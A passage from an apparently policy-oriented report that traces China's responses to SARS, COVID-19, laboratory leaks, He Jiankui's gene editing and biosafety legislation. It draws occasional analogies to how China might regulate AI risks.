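### Why the leadership reversed course

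Scholars have offered at least five explanations for the reversal: the spread to the capital, exposure by an insider, foreign pressure, economic loss, and the interests of the new leaders. They are hard to separate because most of the events happened within a few weeks of one another.

The epidemic in Beijing threatened the leaders themselves, and that probably influenced their response. But the virus had been in the city for six weeks before the Standing Committee acted. Either the central leadership didn't know how far it had spread, or its presence in Beijing was not enough to change the policy.

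Foreign pressure seems to have put SARS on the leadership's agenda. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. At the end of the month, the Wall Street Journal called for other countries to suspend travel links with China. Two days later, the WHO advised against travel to Guangdong and Hong Kong, and China's cabinet met the same day. The legal scholar David Fidler points out in *China Confronts 'New World Order'* that China had no international duty to report SARS, because the rules then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The pressure was on China's reputation and economy, and at first it led to little more than a visit to Guangdong by WHO experts and another false assurance to the public.

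The Jamestown Foundation's *SARS Crisis* argues that the leaders responded only when they saw in late March that SARS endangered foreign trade and investment. That fits the dates, but the leaders must have been reacting to losses they feared, since the worst quarter for the economy had not yet begun. Economic interest had also discouraged openness, as Guangdong's government had weighed the effect on local business when it decided how much to tell the public.

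Tony Saich, a scholar of Chinese politics, writes in the Financial Times article *The Real Fallout From China's Chernobyl* that it took "an incensed military doctor" to force the leaders to act. Mulvenon also counts the revelations of that doctor, Jiang Yanyong, among the most important causes of the reversal. But Wen complained about the army a day before TIME published them, so the central government was already uneasy. Huang puts more weight on the fact that the state could no longer keep the public ignorant. About 41 per cent of city residents had heard of the disease through unofficial channels, and Jiang's letter was the most damaging of many leaks.

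Hu and Wen also stood to gain. They wanted to seem closer to ordinary people than Jiang Zemin had, and Zhang, the health minister, had once been Jiang's personal doctor. Link believes they decided on the dismissals without consulting Jiang. But Meng, the mayor, was Hu's own ally, and Mulvenon interprets his dismissal as a way to balance the losses between the two camps. Wu Yi and Wang Qishan, who replaced them, were powerful enough to make other officials cooperate. Factional interests therefore explain who lost their jobs better than they explain why the policy changed.

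Public exposure of the false official figures is the best single explanation for when China's leaders reversed course. At a meeting on 2 April they endorsed the claim that SARS was under control, and at another on 17 April they ordered honest reporting. The leaders were the same at both meetings. By the first, the virus had already reached Beijing, and the WHO issued its travel warning that day. The biggest change between the meetings was that Jiang Yanyong, and then the WHO's inspectors, publicly proved the figures false. The epidemic had also grown, which may have contributed to the reversal.

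### How much evidence it took

SARS belongs with the cases of mass harm at home, and the response reached the highest level, national mobilisation. It got there in steps:

| Date (2003) | Evidence available | Response | Level of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Experts' report on an outbreak in a few cities | Notice to Guangdong's hospitals | Guidance, in one province |
| 11 February | 305 cases, five deaths | Press conference | Statement |
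| 2 April | More than 1,000 cases; infections abroad | Cabinet declares the disease under control | Statement |
| Mid-April | Proof of hidden cases in the capital | Daily reporting of cases becomes compulsory | Binding rule |
| From 17 April | Nearly 2,000 cases nationwide | Dismissals, quarantine, national headquarters | National mobilisation |

SARS killed few people by the standards of Chinese public health. By 30 April, when the mobilisation was already under way, it had killed 159 people in China, according to ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS*. Tuberculosis killed more than 100,000 a year, as deLisle notes, without prompting a similar mobilisation. SARS was new, nobody knew how far it would spread, and it had made the government look dishonest to the world. An AI accident with those features might set off a drastic response after relatively few deaths, while a much larger but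 familiar harm might not.

SARS showed that the Chinese state can deny a danger for months and then mobilize the whole country against it within days. It also showed that the health ministry can know of a serious outbreak long before the country's leaders act. We can't tell from this one case how often this happens, or whether the leadership would have reversed course without the whistleblower.

Huang blames part of the delay on collective leadership, in which several men of similar rank had to agree. Xi now needs less agreement. In 2003, this might have saved some of the two weeks between the April meetings, but it would have done little about the months in which lower-level officials withheld the facts.

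### The new rules

The government issued regulations on public health emergencies on 12 May 2003, less than a month after the reversal. They covered widespread diseases of unknown cause as well as known epidemics, which closed the gap that had left SARS off the list. In an emergency, the cabinet had to set up a headquarters that included the relevant ministries and the army. Fewsmith thought this could be a breakthrough because it would put military hospitals under civilian direction. The duty to report truthfully impressed Fewsmith less, since the 1989 law had already made concealment illegal.

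The regulations gave the public no matching right to information. On the day they came out, a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread rumours about SARS could go to prison for up to five years. *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*, from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, concludes that the government wanted more information to reach Beijing while it kept control of what the press and private citizens could publish.

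The most practical reform was the internet-based reporting system, which let hospitals report suspected SARS cases to the Chinese CDC and the ministry without going through city and provincial health offices. From 2004 the government extended it to other infectious diseases across the country. The system still depended on doctors recognising what to report and on hospitals being willing to report it, and most hospitals answered to local governments.

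SARS returned only briefly, in 2004, partly through leaks from a Beijing laboratory, but the reforms expanded to cover other kinds of danger. In August 2007 the national legislature passed the Emergency Response Law, which took effect that November. It applied to natural disasters, industrial accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public order. The law required local governments to report emergencies promptly to their superiors and forbade them to falsify or conceal the facts, but it did not remove officials' career reasons for hiding bad news.

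## COVID-19: from the first cases to lockdown, and the exit in 2022

China entered the winter of 2019 much better prepared for a new virus than it had been for SARS. It had good laboratories, a law against concealing emergencies and a network through which hospitals could report unexplained pneumonia cases directly to Beijing. A Chinese company identified the new coronavirus within three weeks of the first recorded case, but the government did not tell the public that the virus spread between people until 20 January 2020. Three days later it closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. It kept strict controls for nearly three years, then dropped most of them in a single day in December 2022. Scientists and governments still dispute where the virus came from.

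### Late December: laboratory results and a leak

The first recorded patient fell ill on 8 December, according to Oxford University Press' *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), which draws on the political scientist Dali Yang's book *Wuhan*. On 24 December, doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital took lung fluid from a 65-year-old deliveryman who worked at the city's Huanan seafood market and sent it to Vision Medicals, a genomics company in Guangzhou. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) reports that the company telephoned the hospital three days later to say it had found a new coronavirus. Its executives then went to Wuhan to talk to hospital and disease control officials. By 29 December a larger company, BGI, had sequenced another patient's sample and found a virus about 80 per cent similar to the one that causes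 SARS.

Vision Medicals, a private company, detected a dangerous virus and reported it to the authorities. An AI developer with an alarming test result would have to do roughly the same. Vision Medicals also shared its data with the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a state institute, but Swaine (2020), in *Chinese Crisis Decision Making*, could not establish whether the academy acted on the data.

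Doctors were sending warnings too. On 29 December Zhang Jixian, who worked at a provincial hospital in Wuhan, reported seven unexplained pneumonias to the city and provincial health commissions. The first three patients came from one family with no known link to the market. But most patients known at that point did have one, and the next day a team of local investigators limited the definition of a case to pneumonia patients who had been exposed to the market and their relatives.

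On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals emergency notices asking for cases and demanding secrecy, and somebody leaked them online. The same evening several doctors, including the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, privately warned friends and colleagues about a laboratory result that was positive for SARS. The Beijing company that produced the result had mistaken the new virus for SARS. Caixin's reporters found that this mistake set off the first public alarm, while only a small group saw the more accurate results.

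Gao Fu, the head of the Chinese CDC, also found out that night. The Independent quotes him as saying "everyone saw it on the internet". The National Health Commission, the successor to the health ministry, sent experts to Wuhan the next morning. On 31 December the city announced 27 cases of viral pneumonia and did not mention a coronavirus.

### The first week of January: police and samples

On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours, and state television broadcast the news nationally the next day. On 3 January the police summoned Li and gave him a letter to sign. The letter accused him of seriously disrupting social order and threatened legal punishment if he continued, according to the translation by Human Rights in China, *Wuhan Police's Reprimand of Coronavirus Whistleblower Dr. Li Wenliang*. Li wrote "Understood" on the letter and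 added a fingerprint.

Li caught the virus from a patient and died in early February. The public reaction was so strong that the country's top anti-corruption agency investigated the reprimand and called it inappropriate. The Wuhan police withdrew the letter and apologised on 19 March (Sixth Tone, 2020). According to China Daily's *Probe finds reprimand of doctor inappropriate*, the deputy head of the police station also received an administrative punishment. Other doctors in Wuhan had concluded long before then that speaking up was risky.

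Officials also restricted laboratories. On 1 January someone from the provincial health commission phoned a genomics company and told it to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had. Two days later the National Health Commission forbade institutions to publish anything about the disease. It also ordered laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them to designated institutions, which the order did not name. The head of Guangdong's health commission led a team to Vision Medicals to seize its sample, according to the Deccan Herald's *25 days that changed the world*.

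The commission had a respectable reason to restrict the samples, which it classed as highly dangerous and which few laboratories were qualified to handle. That doesn't explain the ban on publishing, since publishing a genome sequence cannot infect anyone.

The Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen received a sample on 3 January and had the virus's genome by the 5th. He warned the National Health Commission that the virus resembled SARS and spread through the respiratory tract. The Chinese CDC raised its emergency response to the second-highest level the next day, without telling the public. As early as 6 January, according to the Associated Press investigation *Toxic*, health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus. Zhang's team published its sequence on 11 January, and the commission gave the information to the WHO a day later.

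### What Xi knew, and the secret teleconference

Xi said in a speech on 3 February that he had "set requirements" for controlling the disease at a Politburo Standing Committee meeting on 7 January. Qiushi's *Remarks on Novel Coronavirus Response* (2020), the party's translation of the speech, does not give the requirements, and nobody has published them since. Time (2020) noted that state media reports on the day of the meeting contained no remarks by Xi about the virus.

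The party may have publicised the 7 January meeting to show that Xi had been in charge from the start. The claim is more credible because it also meant that he had known about the outbreak for almost two weeks before he said anything in public. The meeting shows that news of the outbreak had reached the highest level of the party within about ten days of the first laboratory result. We don't know whether Xi asked for stricter control of the virus, of the news about it, or both.

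Meanwhile the official count in Wuhan fell. The city had reported 59 suspected cases on 5 January, but on the 11th it reported 41 confirmed cases and said it had found no new patients since the 3rd. The city and province held their annual political meetings from 6 to 17 January, and Almendron's *Wuhan officials tried to cover up covid-19* treats them as a reason for the silence. Hospitals kept admitting people with the same symptoms. If a patient had no link to the market, doctors could not transfer them to the hospital treating the official cases.

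On 13 January, Thailand confirmed that a traveller from Wuhan had the virus, a diagnosis that Wuhan's officials had no control over. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. According to a memo, Ma called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS. The memo said that human-to-human transmission was possible and that the Thai case had changed the situation significantly, and it told every locality to prepare for a pandemic. Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* bases its account on internal documents from an anonymous source. Two other people confirmed the documents' contents.

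The Chinese CDC moved to its highest emergency level on 15 January, and the commission sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions on finding suspected cases, opening fever clinics and protecting staff. It marked them as internal. On the same day Li Qun, who ran the CDC's emergency centre, told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low.

The memo says that Ma was conveying instructions from Xi and Premier Li Keqiang, so the secrecy was probably not the commission's choice alone. The Macau Daily Times reported that the notice the commission published in February about the teleconference left out the parts that showed how worried officials had been.

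### Zhong Nanshan and the closing of Wuhan

The commission sent a third team of experts to Wuhan on 18 January. The team included Zhong Nanshan, a lung specialist whom most Chinese people knew from SARS, and the epidemiologist Li Lanjuan. Swaine thinks health officials in Beijing may have begun to distrust the optimistic local reports. The Hong Kong microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung had also sent Gao Fu evidence on 16 January that the virus spread between people.

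Zhong's team quickly concluded that the virus was spreading between people. On 20 January its members reported to the vice premier responsible for health, and then to a cabinet meeting under Li Keqiang. The cabinet agreed to set up a joint mechanism to control the virus, and heard Li Lanjuan's advice that nobody should enter or leave Wuhan. That evening Zhong told the country on state television that the virus was contagious and that 14 medical workers had caught it. Xi made his first public comments on the outbreak the same day.

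Much of what Zhong's team reported was not new. Doctors in Wuhan had been telling their superiors for weeks that patients were infecting one another. The earlier teams had relied on information from local experts, who were using the market definition. In *Wuhan*, a review of Yang's book, Cheng (2026) stresses that those teams lacked the authority and access to get further. Zhong's reputation made the conclusion hard to ignore, and he arrived after the Thai case had already alarmed Beijing. It is hard to say whether his reputation or the timing mattered more.

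Xi approved the closure of Wuhan and the rest of Hubei province on 22 January. The city announced the closure at about 2:30 the next morning, effective at 10, and around 500,000 people left in between. On 25 January the Standing Committee met again and set up a central leading group. More than 44,000 health workers from the army and every province went to Hubei.

| Date (2019–20) | Evidence available | Response | Level of action |
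|---|---|---|---|
| 27–31 December | Sequences of a SARS-like virus; 27 known cases | Notices to hospitals; public announcement | Guidance and statement, in one city |
| 1–6 January | 59 suspected cases; Zhang Yongzhen's warning | Closure of the market; orders on samples and publication | Binding rule, mostly on information |
| 14–15 January | Case in Thailand; clusters in Wuhan | Secret orders to every province | Binding rule |
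| 20 January | Experts confirm human-to-human spread | Public warning | Statement |
| 22–25 January | Virus in nearly every province | Closure of Hubei; medical teams from the whole country | Halt and national mobilisation |

The official death toll on 22 January was 17, so China's leaders took one of the most drastic public health measures in history based mostly on harm they expected. This is evidence against the view that Beijing acts only after mass harm at home, but it is weak evidence because the leaders already knew from SARS what a virus of this kind could do, and there has been no comparable AI disaster.

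### Why the reporting network failed

Under the rules of the post-SARS network, a hospital that found a pneumonia it couldn't explain had twelve hours to assemble experts. If the experts couldn't explain it either, the hospital had to enter the case online. According to *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases*, China had spent 700 million yuan on the system, which covered 98 per cent of medical institutions above county level.

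Dali Yang told Peaple (2024) that nobody used the case-reporting system for the first reports, which he found "truly shocking". Hospitals instead informed district and city officials, who kept the matter among themselves. Some doctors later tried to use the system, but it did not help. On 9 January Zhongnan Hospital entered two cases and received confirmation that the submission had succeeded, but the cases then disappeared. The Associated Press found that the CDC registered no cases from local officials between 5 and 17 January, but could not determine whether local officials had failed to report them or national officials had failed to record them.

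Yang gives several reasons for the failure. Wuhan had recently hosted the World Military Games and wanted to attract business, and hospitals did not want to admit that their own doctors were infected. City and provincial disease control centres answer to their local health commissions, not the national CDC, so the people responsible for spotting an outbreak worked for those it would embarrass. The market-based case definition was partly an honest mistake. Experts expected the virus to come from animals, as SARS had, and some feared that a wider definition would require too many tests during flu season.

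The case definition made its own error hard to detect. If only people with a link to the market could be counted as cases, every case supported the theory that the market was the source, and closing the market appeared to have ended the outbreak. A reporting rule for AI incidents could fail in the same way. If it covered only cyberattacks and illegal content, a model deceiving its operators would go unreported, and officials could take the lack of reports as good news.

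Officials had also received warnings about the network itself. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* recounts that a 2007 evaluation found doctors underusing the system for unexplained pneumonia. During a bird flu outbreak in 2013, the authorities let doctors report cases without approval from an expert committee. They received 1,118 reports in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. The reports overwhelmed laboratories and investigators, so the authorities brought the committees back, and reporting fell again. Requiring experts to approve every report can suppress important warnings, but removing that requirement takes money and staff that China had evidently not set aside.

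### Concealment or uncertainty?

Swaine is more forgiving. He accepts that the network went unused and that officials suppressed unauthorised discussion, but finds no clear proof that anybody deliberately hid an outbreak they knew to be deadly and highly contagious. Officials remembered the panic over SARS and wanted experts to agree before announcing anything. Strict criteria and level-by-level approvals then caused delays.

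Chinese health officials have defended themselves in similar terms. Liang Wannian, who oversaw the response at the National Health Commission, said that experts had quarantined 700 close contacts of the first patients, including 400 medical workers, and none had shown signs of illness, according to BloombergQuint's *China Health Expert Defends Delay in Confirming Covid's Threat*. In an interview summarised in Caixin's *China Disease Control Official Says Wuhan May Have Hesitated on Virus Response* (2020), Zeng Guang, the CDC's chief epidemiologist, blamed local officials' delay mainly on a lack of scientific understanding but could not rule out other factors. Quillette's *The China Syndrome Part II* (2020) argues that most claims of Chinese dishonesty are wildly exaggerated, although it grants that officials withheld their suspicions in mid-January.

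Some experts defend how officials handled the six days between the teleconference and the public warning. Ray Yip, a former head of the US CDC's office in China, told the Associated Press that officials "may not have said the right thing, but they were doing the right thing". Another expert warned that a premature alarm can make health officials lose credibility they need later.

Uncertainty about whether the virus was spreading between people explains much of the caution in the first days of January. It explains less after that, because officials had created part of the uncertainty themselves by excluding the patients who would have settled the question. It also can't explain why, on 15 January, officials prepared the provinces for a pandemic while telling the public that the risk was low. They may not have been certain that the virus was spreading between people, but they thought it likely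 enough to act on and chose not to tell the public.

### What earlier action would have changed

Lai and co-authors, in a model published in *Nature* in 2020, estimated how much the delay cost. They divided the population of each city into people who were susceptible, exposed, infectious or removed (recovered, isolated or dead). In a model of this type, the number of people whom each patient infects is roughly

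*R* = *β* × *D*

where *β* is the number of infections a patient causes per day and *D* is the number of days the patient can infect others. Travel bans and social distancing lower *β*, and the researchers estimated by how much from mobile phone location data. Finding and isolating patients shortens *D*, which they estimated from the time between a patient's first symptoms and the confirmation of the case. They then ran the model again with the same measures starting on different dates.

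The model put the number of cases in China by the end of February at 114,325. Medical Xpress (2020) reports how many of these earlier action would have prevented, and the remaining cases follow from that:

| Same measures, starting | Reduction in cases | Cases remaining |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 66% | about 39,000 |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% | about 16,000 |
| Three weeks earlier | 95% | about 6,000 |

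Each additional week cuts the remaining cases to a little over a third, as expected in an epidemic that nearly triples every week. The exact percentages are less certain. The Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's review, *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, notes that the model assumes patients infect nobody once the authorities detect them. The model also implies that China found more than half of all infections, but the real epidemic may have been much larger.

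The bigger problem is political, because no government would have closed Wuhan three weeks earlier, around 2 January, when the city had announced 27 cases and no deaths. Acting one week earlier is more realistic, because Beijing had already sent its secret instructions by 16 January. A public warning that day would have been weaker than the full set of measures in the model, but Yang thinks just mentioning a SARS-like virus would have persuaded most people to take precautions.

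The delay also did more harm than it would have done in 2003, because people travelled more. On the first day of the Spring Festival travel season, 270,000 rail passengers left Wuhan, compared with 68,000 in the SARS year, according to *Politics of China's COVID-19 Crisis Management* (2020). The number of provinces with confirmed cases rose from four on 20 January to 30 of 31 four days later, while SARS had taken months to reach 26. If a dangerous AI model could spread over the internet, it would spread faster than this.

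Twenty-four days passed between Vision Medicals' phone call and Zhong's television interview. For most of that time, the main obstacle was the filtering of information in Wuhan, which national experts and censors made worse. By the last six days, Beijing had recognised the danger but was keeping it from the public. The government was much faster than during SARS, but better laboratories had sped up the discovery of the virus more than the response to it.

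### Why zero-COVID was hard to revise

The controls of early 2020 became a standing policy known as zero-COVID, which combined mass testing, contact tracing, quarantine and local lockdowns wherever cases appeared. For two years it worked well. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which used internet searches for mourning and funeral terms to estimate deaths, estimated about 1.48 million fewer deaths than expected between January 2020 and November 2022. The policy became much harder to defend in 2022, when the Omicron variant spread so easily that containing it required ever larger lockdowns.

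By then Xi had publicly committed himself to the policy. In his February 2020 speech he called the campaign a people's war, said all the leadership's judgements had been accurate, and promised to punish officials who failed to carry out its decisions. Under such pressure, local officials did more than Beijing asked, as they had during SARS. Ran's *Wuhan*, another review of Yang's book, describes this "over-implementation" as typical of campaigns under Xi.

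Experts who questioned zero-COVID got little hearing. In 2021 the Shanghai infectious disease specialist Zhang Wenhong suggested that China would have to learn to live with the virus, and a former health minister publicly attacked the idea of coexistence. In April 2022 Zhong Nanshan co-wrote an article in an English-language Chinese journal, saying that China could not pursue zero-COVID in the long run. Censors removed a Chinese version. A month later the Standing Committee told officials to fight all words and acts that distorted, doubted or denied the policy. Zhong had as much prestige as in January 2020, when he supplied the evidence for one of Xi's policies, but now he was contradicting one.

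The leadership also had a serious argument for waiting. In May 2022, Cai and co-authors projected that an Omicron wave could cause 1.55 million deaths in China over six months if the government lifted the controls without further preparation (recounted in Fung, Liang and colleagues, *Excess mortality in Mainland China*, 2026). They also recommended a way to reopen safely in stages, so officials could read the study as a reason either to keep the controls or to start preparing to end them.

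China's government prepared too little for reopening. It had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, but its vaccines worked less well against Omicron, and it never authorised foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens. In November 2022 only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster. Few people had natural immunity either, because few had been infected. Reopening therefore remained dangerous, which gave the government a reason to postpone it again.

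### The exit and its cost

The government eased the rules slightly on 11 November 2022. On 24 November an apartment fire in Urumqi, in China's far west, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue. Crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities over the following days, and some called for Xi to step down. On 7 December the government abandoned most of the controls at once.

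The protests probably explain how quickly China abandoned zero-COVID better than why it did so. The first easing came almost two weeks before the fire. Fung and colleagues note that the government was already reconsidering the policy in November and that Omicron seems to have been spreading across the country despite the lockdowns. The controls were failing and were very expensive for local governments and businesses.

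About nine in ten people in mainland China caught the virus between mid-December and mid-January. The Chinese CDC confirmed about 81,000 deaths in hospitals by 30 January 2023. Independent estimates of the excess, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times, are far higher:

- 0.71 million, from the same study of internet searches.
- 0.92 million in urban areas alone, from obituaries at academic institutions.
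- 1.35 million, from a survey that asked people about deaths in their families.
- 1.87 million among people aged 30 and over, in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, with a range from 0.71 to 4.43 million.

Fung and colleagues rate all four as having a high risk of bias, since none of the researchers could see official death records. Du, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, instead simulated the spread of the virus and estimated 1.41 million deaths. The best local evidence comes from the death register of one Shanghai district, which recorded 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks when researchers expected about 7,650. Shanghai may not be typical, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the official total.

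Some of these people would have died in any reopening. The study of internet searches finds that zero-COVID saved about 767,000 lives, after subtracting the deaths that followed it. But that study's estimate of the national death toll is the lowest, and using one of the higher estimates would eliminate most or all of the gain. A slower exit, after a campaign to vaccinate the old, would very likely have saved more lives.

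The leadership delayed ending zero-COVID for a different reason than it had delayed starting it. In January 2020 it lacked some of the facts, and it acted within three days once respected experts supplied them. In 2022 it had the facts and the projections for months, but it had no way to change course without admitting that Xi's policy had stopped working, and expert argument did not provide one.

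Both kinds of delay could occur with AI. If Beijing halted AI development after a disaster, local officials might enforce the halt more broadly and for longer than the danger justified. Until then, the policy identified with Xi is to spread AI rapidly through the economy. A scientist who warned that this policy had become dangerous would be in a position closer to Zhong's in 2022 than in 2020.

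## How laboratory leaks, edited babies and a pandemic produced biosafety law

SARS and COVID-19 both led to new laws, and the dates of those laws can show how long China takes to turn a known danger into a binding rule. Biosafety is a good field for measuring this because Chinese ministries had identified most of its dangers years before serious penalties applied to them.

The Chinese term *shengwu anquan* covers both biosafety (preventing accidents with dangerous organisms) and biosecurity (preventing their deliberate misuse). In ascending order of authority, ministries issue measures and guidelines, the State Council issues regulations, and the national legislature passes laws. Only the legislature can create a crime, so penalties tend to be light when only ministries regulate a danger.

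### A leak from a Beijing laboratory

After the 2003 epidemic, 13 institutions in Beijing stored SARS specimens, and some of them experimented on the live virus. At the National Institute of Virology, part of the Chinese CDC, researchers treated live virus with chemicals meant to kill it, then used it in an ordinary laboratory that normally studied diarrhoea. Nobody had checked that the treatment worked (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006, in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*).

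Two workers fell ill in early February 2004, and tests later found SARS antibodies in both. On 25 March a graduate student from Anhui province developed a fever. She infected a nurse in Beijing and her mother, who died, and the nurse infected five more people. On 22 April the health ministry reported a suspected case to the WHO. The leak infected 11 people in all, and officials quarantined 862.

The danger was already known, because laboratory workers had caught SARS in Singapore in September 2003 and in Taiwan that December, and the WHO had issued guidelines for handling the virus. According to a health official cited in China Daily's *New regulations on lab safety kick off* (2004), three Chinese ministries had each published rules on laboratory safety, but the country had no unified regulation.

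The government punished people first. On 1 July the director of the Chinese CDC and a deputy resigned, and the ministry removed three other officials. Vice Premier Wu Yi said that day that the State Council was drafting a regulation, according to Zhang (2004), in *Officials punished for SARS virus leak*. It came out on 12 November and took effect at once. Several articles of the State Council's *病原微生物实验室生物安全管理条例* (2004) correspond closely to mistakes at the virology institute:

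- Researchers had relied on an unproven way to kill the virus. A national expert committee now had to review any new technique for work on highly dangerous pathogens.
- They had handled SARS material in an ordinary laboratory. The regulation limited experiments on such pathogens to approved laboratories at the top two of four safety levels.
- Doctors took four weeks to diagnose the student. Laboratories now had to send someone to hospital with a sick worker, who had to tell the doctors which pathogens they had handled.
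- The CDC had failed to report that its researchers were ill. A laboratory now had two hours to report a confirmed leak or infection to the county health department, which had two more hours to tell its superiors and the national ministry.

On paper, word of a leak should therefore reach Beijing within four hours, without waiting for the city and the province to pass it on. Experts probably had a lot of influence on these details. A panel of seven had traced the cause with WHO support, and the ministry released the panel's findings on the day it announced the punishments, according to Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004). But earlier expert guidelines had not been enough to get a regulation written.

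Enforcement looks weaker than the law's text. Most violations bring only a warning unless they cause an epidemic or other serious harm, and local inspectors rely mainly on the laboratories' own records. The army supervises its own laboratories, which is worrying because its hospitals hid SARS patients in 2003. *Mining and quantitative evaluation of the laboratory biosafety policy in China* lists further accidents, including infections with haemorrhagic fever at universities in 2005 and 2007. In 2010, 28 students caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock, after dissecting sheep in class.

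### He Jiankui and the missing crime

Chinese researchers first edited human embryos in 2015, using embryos that could not develop into babies. The experiment harmed nobody but set off a fierce international debate. Enkai Zhang's history of the rules, *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* (2026), finds that the experiment directly prompted two sets of ministry measures. The first, in 2016, required hospitals to have ethics committees for research on people. The second, in 2017, put human gene editing in the highest of three risk classes.

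These measures did not deter everyone, and the legal penalties for making an edited baby were small. The Library of Congress (2018) found that ethics guidelines from 2003 prohibited it but set no punishment. Under the rules on assisted reproduction, a clinic could be fined up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300), and the criminal code had no offence that covered it.

On 26 November 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in an open letter the same day. Several well-known foreign researchers later published a call in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable gene editing.

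On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for illegal medical practice. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), the court also convicted two colleagues, and a third edited baby had been born by then. Chinese bioethicists writing for The Hastings Center called it ridiculous to reduce the scandal to that charge, but explained that nothing else He had done was a crime in China.

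The first major regulation after the scandal, the State Council's *中华人民共和国人类遗传资源管理条例* (2019), deals with human genetic resources rather than gene editing. These resources are tissue samples that contain genes and the data that scientists derive from them. The regulation took effect on 1 July 2019, seven months after He's announcement, but the science ministry had submitted a draft in January 2016, almost three years before the scandal. It did so because samples kept leaving the country illegally, as officials explain in the Xuancheng Science and Technology Bureau's *《中华人民共和国人类遗传资源管理条例》答记者问* (2019).

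China Daily's *人类遗传资源 (rénlèi yíchuán zīyuán)* (2019) reports that the drafters revised the regulation on human genetic resources again after the edited-babies scandal. The regulation requires work on human genetics to follow ethical principles, but most of it controls who may collect, store and export genetic material. It would have done little to stop a Chinese scientist from implanting edited embryos in Shenzhen.

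A rule that fits He's offence took much longer. Since 1 March 2021, a new section of the criminal code has prohibited implanting edited or cloned human embryos in people or animals. According to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the section was clearly connected with the scandal. It closed the gap that the bioethicists had described and is stricter than the temporary halt that the foreign researchers had asked for. The trial had also made the gap obvious to any lawyer, so it's unclear how much the bioethicists contributed.

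Chinese ethicists had made broader proposals in *Nature* in May 2019. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* summarises six of them, including registration, monitoring and public education. In October 2019 the government set up a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. Enkai Zhang notes that the committee is an expert body whose guidelines lack legal force.

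The most commercially important rule took the longest. In 2019 the health commission published a draft regulation on new biomedical treatments. It classed gene editing as high-risk and required government approval before clinical research. The final version, the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), did not take effect until 1 May 2026. The lawyers Gu, Zheng and colleagues note that in the six years between the draft and the final version, regulators kept refining the rules for drugs while the rules for treatments fell behind.

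Some gaps in the rules remained for years. In *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* (2022), Peng, Lv and colleagues found that China had no single law on heritable gene editing and that it was unclear which agency was in charge of it. Joy Zhang of the University of Kent warned in Times Higher Education's *China 'must close gene editing loopholes'* (2023) that privately funded researchers could still bypass rules for publicly funded research.

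### Ten thousand infections in Lanzhou

In July and August 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, the capital of the north-western province of Gansu, used expired disinfectant, and live brucellosis bacteria escaped in its exhaust. The disease rarely kills, but it can cause recurring fevers, chronic fatigue and arthritis. The company concealed the leak at first and local authorities played it down. Caixin Global's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020) reports that many patients missed the period when treatment works best as a result.

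In December 2019 the authorities acknowledged 203 positive tests. The number had passed 3,000 by the end of February, according to Caixin Global's *Northwest China's Lanzhou Finally Recognizes Extent of Last Year's Brucellosis Outbreak* (2020). The city's health commission did not issue a fuller notice until September 2020, the day after Caixin put the story on its magazine's cover. By December the official count was 10,528, more than 50 times the original figure.

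The factory lost its licence to make brucellosis vaccine, and its operator agreed to pay 80 million yuan in compensation, up from a planned 30 million. Eight executives were warned, removed from their posts or otherwise disciplined, according to Sixth Tone's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Patients to Receive Payouts From Factory*. Caixin Global's editorial *Brucellosis Outbreak Offers an Opportunity to Promote Rule of Law* (2020) complained that nobody had said whether the factory or those responsible would face legal punishment.

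No new national rule seems to have followed the Lanzhou outbreak. Enkai Zhang links many of China's biosafety rules to particular crises, but none to Lanzhou. The 2004 SARS leak infected only 11 people but produced a national regulation in under seven months, so the number of people harmed does not predict the response very well here. SARS had recently frightened the whole country, it could spread between people, and the WHO was involved from the start. Brucellosis was familiar and seldom spreads between people, and by the time the public learned how many had caught it in Lanzhou, attention had shifted to COVID-19.

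The timing may also have mattered. When the scale of the leak became public, the legislature was a month away from passing a general biosecurity law, and officials could reasonably have thought that law would be enough.

### The Biosecurity Law

The law began as a low priority. NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* records that the legislature put it in Category III of its five-year plan, for subjects that need more study. Legislators still gave a draft its first reading on 21 October 2019, two months before the first reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. According to China Policy's *Xi Jinping*, the little discussion it received was mostly about the misuse of biotechnology.

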